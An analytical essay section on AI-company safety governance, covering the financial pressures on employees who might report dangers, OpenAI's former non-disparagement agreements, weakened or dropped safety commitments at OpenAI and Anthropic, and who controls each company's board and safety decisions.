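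Limiting which employees can speak is a poor way to protect secrets. The Attorney General would receive the same information from a safety tester or an engineer on another team, and the engineer may be the only one who saw the dangerous run. A law can protect secrets more directly by limiting who may receive them and how, as California already does, and then protect everyone who works on the model when they report a danger.

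## What happens to safeguards when they cost money

An employee with a good legal claim can still lose a lot of money by reporting a danger, and a company can lose far more by acting on the report. Some, but not all, safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have survived this financial pressure.

### What one person stands to lose

A worried employee can weigh what she might achieve by speaking against what it might cost her. If she were purely calculating, she would speak when

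chance of changing the decision × what the change is worth to her > chance of reprisal × what reprisal would cost her.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer wants to delay a launch. She thinks an objection has a 5% chance of succeeding, and a delay matters as much to her as $1 million would. She puts the chance of losing her job at 10%, and that would cost her $300,000 in pay. Small changes to these assumptions reverse her decision:

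| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does she speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her pay is at stake | 5% × $1 million = $50,000 | 10% × $300,000 = $30,000 | Yes |
| She would also lose $2 million in shares | $50,000 | 10% × $2.3 million = $230,000 | No |
| Only her pay is at stake, but a colleague's dismissal raises her estimate of the risk to 25% | $50,000 | 25% × $300,000 = $75,000 | No |
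| Her shares are at stake, but an anonymous channel cuts the risk to 2% | $50,000 | 2% × $2.3 million = $46,000 | Yes |

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity (shares or rights to shares). Equity normally vests in stages, so an employee keeps each portion only if she still works there on a certain date. If $500,000 of the engineer's shares vest in two months, objecting today rather than after that date adds 10% × $500,000 = $50,000 to her expected cost. That alone cancels the expected benefit of objecting. If the launch is in ten days, she can't wait for the shares to vest and still object before the launch.

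A coworker's dismissal can make an employee think speaking up is riskier, even if the reason for the dismissal is disputed. OpenAI denies retaliating against the executive who opposed adult content, but Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove it had, and that this is a warning to everyone still at the company.

Real people don't decide this way, and some speak up even when the calculation favors silence. But the calculation does show a problem that remains even if everyone is sensible. The engineer weighs only what the delay is worth to her. If the launch endangers thousands of strangers, their safety counts only as far as she cares about it, so employees will tend to speak up less often than the public would want.

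Equity can also make people freer to dissent. Someone who has already sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to lose a job. Anthropic's stock market listing may embolden its longest-serving staff once they can sell, while recent hires are still waiting for their shares to vest.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

OpenAI could not fire employees who had already left, but until May 2024 it could still deter them from criticizing the company. Its non-disparagement agreements barred departing employees from doing so for the rest of their lives, and anyone who broke this rule could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2024).

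Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned that April, although he risked losing nearly $2 million. If he had been certain he would lose the money and thought his warning had a 5% chance of changing anything, then by the calculation above, speaking would have been worthwhile only if the change was worth $40 million to him. Very few people would value a change that highly, so such a clause can silence nearly everyone who worries about money at all.

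After press coverage, OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that keeps people quiet, so his statement shows little about how well the clause had worked.

The whistleblowers who complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that July objected to more than the ban on criticism. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had:

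- made no exception for telling the Commission about securities violations;
- required the company's consent before staff disclosed confidential information to federal authorities;
- required staff to keep the agreements themselves confidential;
- made staff give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The third item probably helped keep the others in place, because a lawyer or journalist can't criticize a contract that nobody is allowed to show them. Later that month, OpenAI told senators that it had voided the non-disparagement clauses for all current and former employees, and that its handbook allowed reports to any government agency. Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked which would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employment agreement. The question matters because a nervous employee will look first at the contract she signed. The Commission does not appear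 to have announced any action on the complaint.

Anthropic had used some non-disparagement agreements too. One of its founders said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic now promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose such terms in a way that could discourage anyone from raising safety concerns publicly, and not to stop people from disclosing that such a clause exists.

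Jacob Coxon gave up shares without any such clause. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, and that employees' equity didn't vest until six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Giving up the money makes his warning more credible. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a warning that neither company was acting responsibly was unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

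### Promises that became expensive

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be available over four years. Computing power is among an AI company's largest costs, and product teams could not use the chips that the safety team was using. The team never got what OpenAI had promised, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. OpenAI broke up the team after ten months and does not appear to have explained the shortfall.

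The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and none of what it acquired later. If the company's supply doubled every year, that amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later. OpenAI published no figures on how much the team used, so outsiders learned of the problem only when people talked to the press. Even staff could find it hard to keep track of such commitments. A former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

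OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to be better at dangerous tasks, such as bioengineering. Such tests matter because someone who stole a model, or a determined customer, might train it the same way. Asked about a separate report that it had cut testing time from months to days, OpenAI said its safety practices were still "really rigorous".

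The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

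Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the general commitment to pause from its framework. In 2024 it had described the framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

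Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, a company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible".

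Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

These are serious reasons, and Anthropic said it had considered keeping its old wording and defining the higher requirements so weakly that it would always meet them, but had rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. But it also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", which means it removed the commitment before finding out what keeping it would cost. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

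That last conclusion is too strong, because Anthropic did carry out the part of the policy that it had to act on first. In May 2025 it activated a set of safeguards called ASL-3, including software that blocks dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it later wrote that it had done so "at reasonable costs". But in the same month it made the standard a little easier to meet by amending the security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic called the revision minor and said that the dangers at that level did not warrant such protection.

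The current policy contains promises that depend on competitors. They apply to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

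Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor has weak safeguards. This is the situation Anthropic describes as dangerous, and the one in which a safety researcher there would most want a rule to cite. For such cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

### Who can overrule the guardians

OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in a written agreement with California's attorney general, so its executives can't remove them just by changing a policy.

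In ordinary cases, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee has to step in to stop a release, and there appears to be no public case of it doing so. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also becomes richer when the company's value rises. OpenAI has reduced the overlap for two directors. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board without a vote.

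Anthropic's board has seven seats. Since the November listing, the seven founders have jointly held a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of three directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through its own share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that people who buy Anthropic's stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

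The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, but it can be overruled on one of them. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. It can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. So the founders can fill three seats and the trust can freely fill three, and employees may decide the seventh if the founders and the trust disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

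Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock that lets employees other than the founders vote on only a few matters. This gives ordinary staff unusual power, and a worried safety team could use it to campaign for a cautious director. But the voters also own shares whose price could fall if that director delayed a product.

A vacant board seat can matter as much as the rules. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by late October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive could normally break a tie under the charter in force shortly before the listing. The trust could have regained its majority at any time by appointing a replacement.

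Unlike the trustees, the founders have a large financial stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. At a market value of $1 trillion, each stake would be worth about $14 billion, of which the founder would keep about $2.8 billion after giving away the 80% they have pledged. The founders may well put safety first, but a decision that halved the company's value would cost them a lot of money.

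The trust has no direct veto over changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust could replace most of the directors over a change it disliked, but that would be a drastic response to the loss of one paragraph. It gained a more practical power in April 2026, when Anthropic let it demand outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

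It is also unclear who could dismantle the trust. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough majority of stockholders could check the trustees' power when Anthropic created the trust, and the required majority was to grow over time. A pseudonymous writer, loops, found no such power in the charter in force before the listing and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

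### When a safeguard lasts

These cases suggest the hypothesis that a safeguard lasts when the people it restrains can't change it alone and outsiders would see them remove it, which would be embarrassing.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it? | Would outsiders notice? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for OpenAI's Superalignment team | Executives | Only if someone talked | Reportedly never delivered |
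| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Executives and the board | Yes | Dropped |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Executives and the board | Mostly | Kept, with one requirement narrowed |
| The nonprofit's control of OpenAI | OpenAI, but state attorneys general could object | Yes | Kept in a new form |
| The OpenAI board's power to dismiss Altman in 2023 | In law, not Altman | Yes | Used, then reversed in four days |

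The nonprofit's control of OpenAI is the best evidence for the hypothesis. Aprill thinks the final settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to prefer those proposals, but it needed to satisfy officials it did not employ.

Public disclosure does not by itself protect a safeguard. Anthropic announced the change to its commitment to pause, explained it at length and accepted the criticism. California law now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks, which should make quiet removals rarer, but a company can still publish a justification and go ahead. A change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might not trigger even that duty, because the company addresses the state's requirements in a separate document, its Frontier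 Compliance Framework.

The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 is the strongest counterexample. Altman could not legally overrule the directors, and the dispute was public, but he returned after employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for his reinstatement. A legal power to remove a chief executive is of little use if using it would destroy the company, and the same could be true of Anthropic's trust. Boeing had a similar weakness, since only the government could change the certification rules but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking for compliance.

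Other cases count against the hypothesis. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in 2026 even though its executives could have carried on, and Anthropic could have weakened its ASL-3 safeguards much more than it did. Leaders sometimes keep an expensive safeguard because they believe in it, fear an accident or want customers to trust them. The hypothesis is therefore better as a guide to which safeguards would survive if a leader left or changed their mind than as a claim that no others survive. Five cases from two companies can't establish even that firmly, particularly since the outcomes were known before anyone proposed the hypothesis.

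### Whether commercial success pays for safety

Anthropic argues that commercial success makes its safety work possible. Studying the most advanced models requires a lot of computing power and highly paid researchers, and a company that falls far behind may have neither. Such a company also has less influence. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and that these frameworks later helped shape laws. A small research institute would probably have had more trouble setting an example.

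Money can also make a delay affordable. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If delaying a model by four weeks cost it a tenth of its revenue for those weeks, it would lose roughly $500 million, or about 0.4% of its cash.

However, success also creates obligations that a company can meet only with more success. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, six times its cash. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). So the founders' share protects Anthropic from angry stockholders, but the company must still meet its contracts. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a statement that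 Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

The argument that success pays for safety therefore justifies earning money much better than it justifies rejecting a particular delay. A company with this much cash can easily afford to spend four weeks investigating a strange test result. A manager who tells an engineer that the company can't afford the delay should have to show her the figures.
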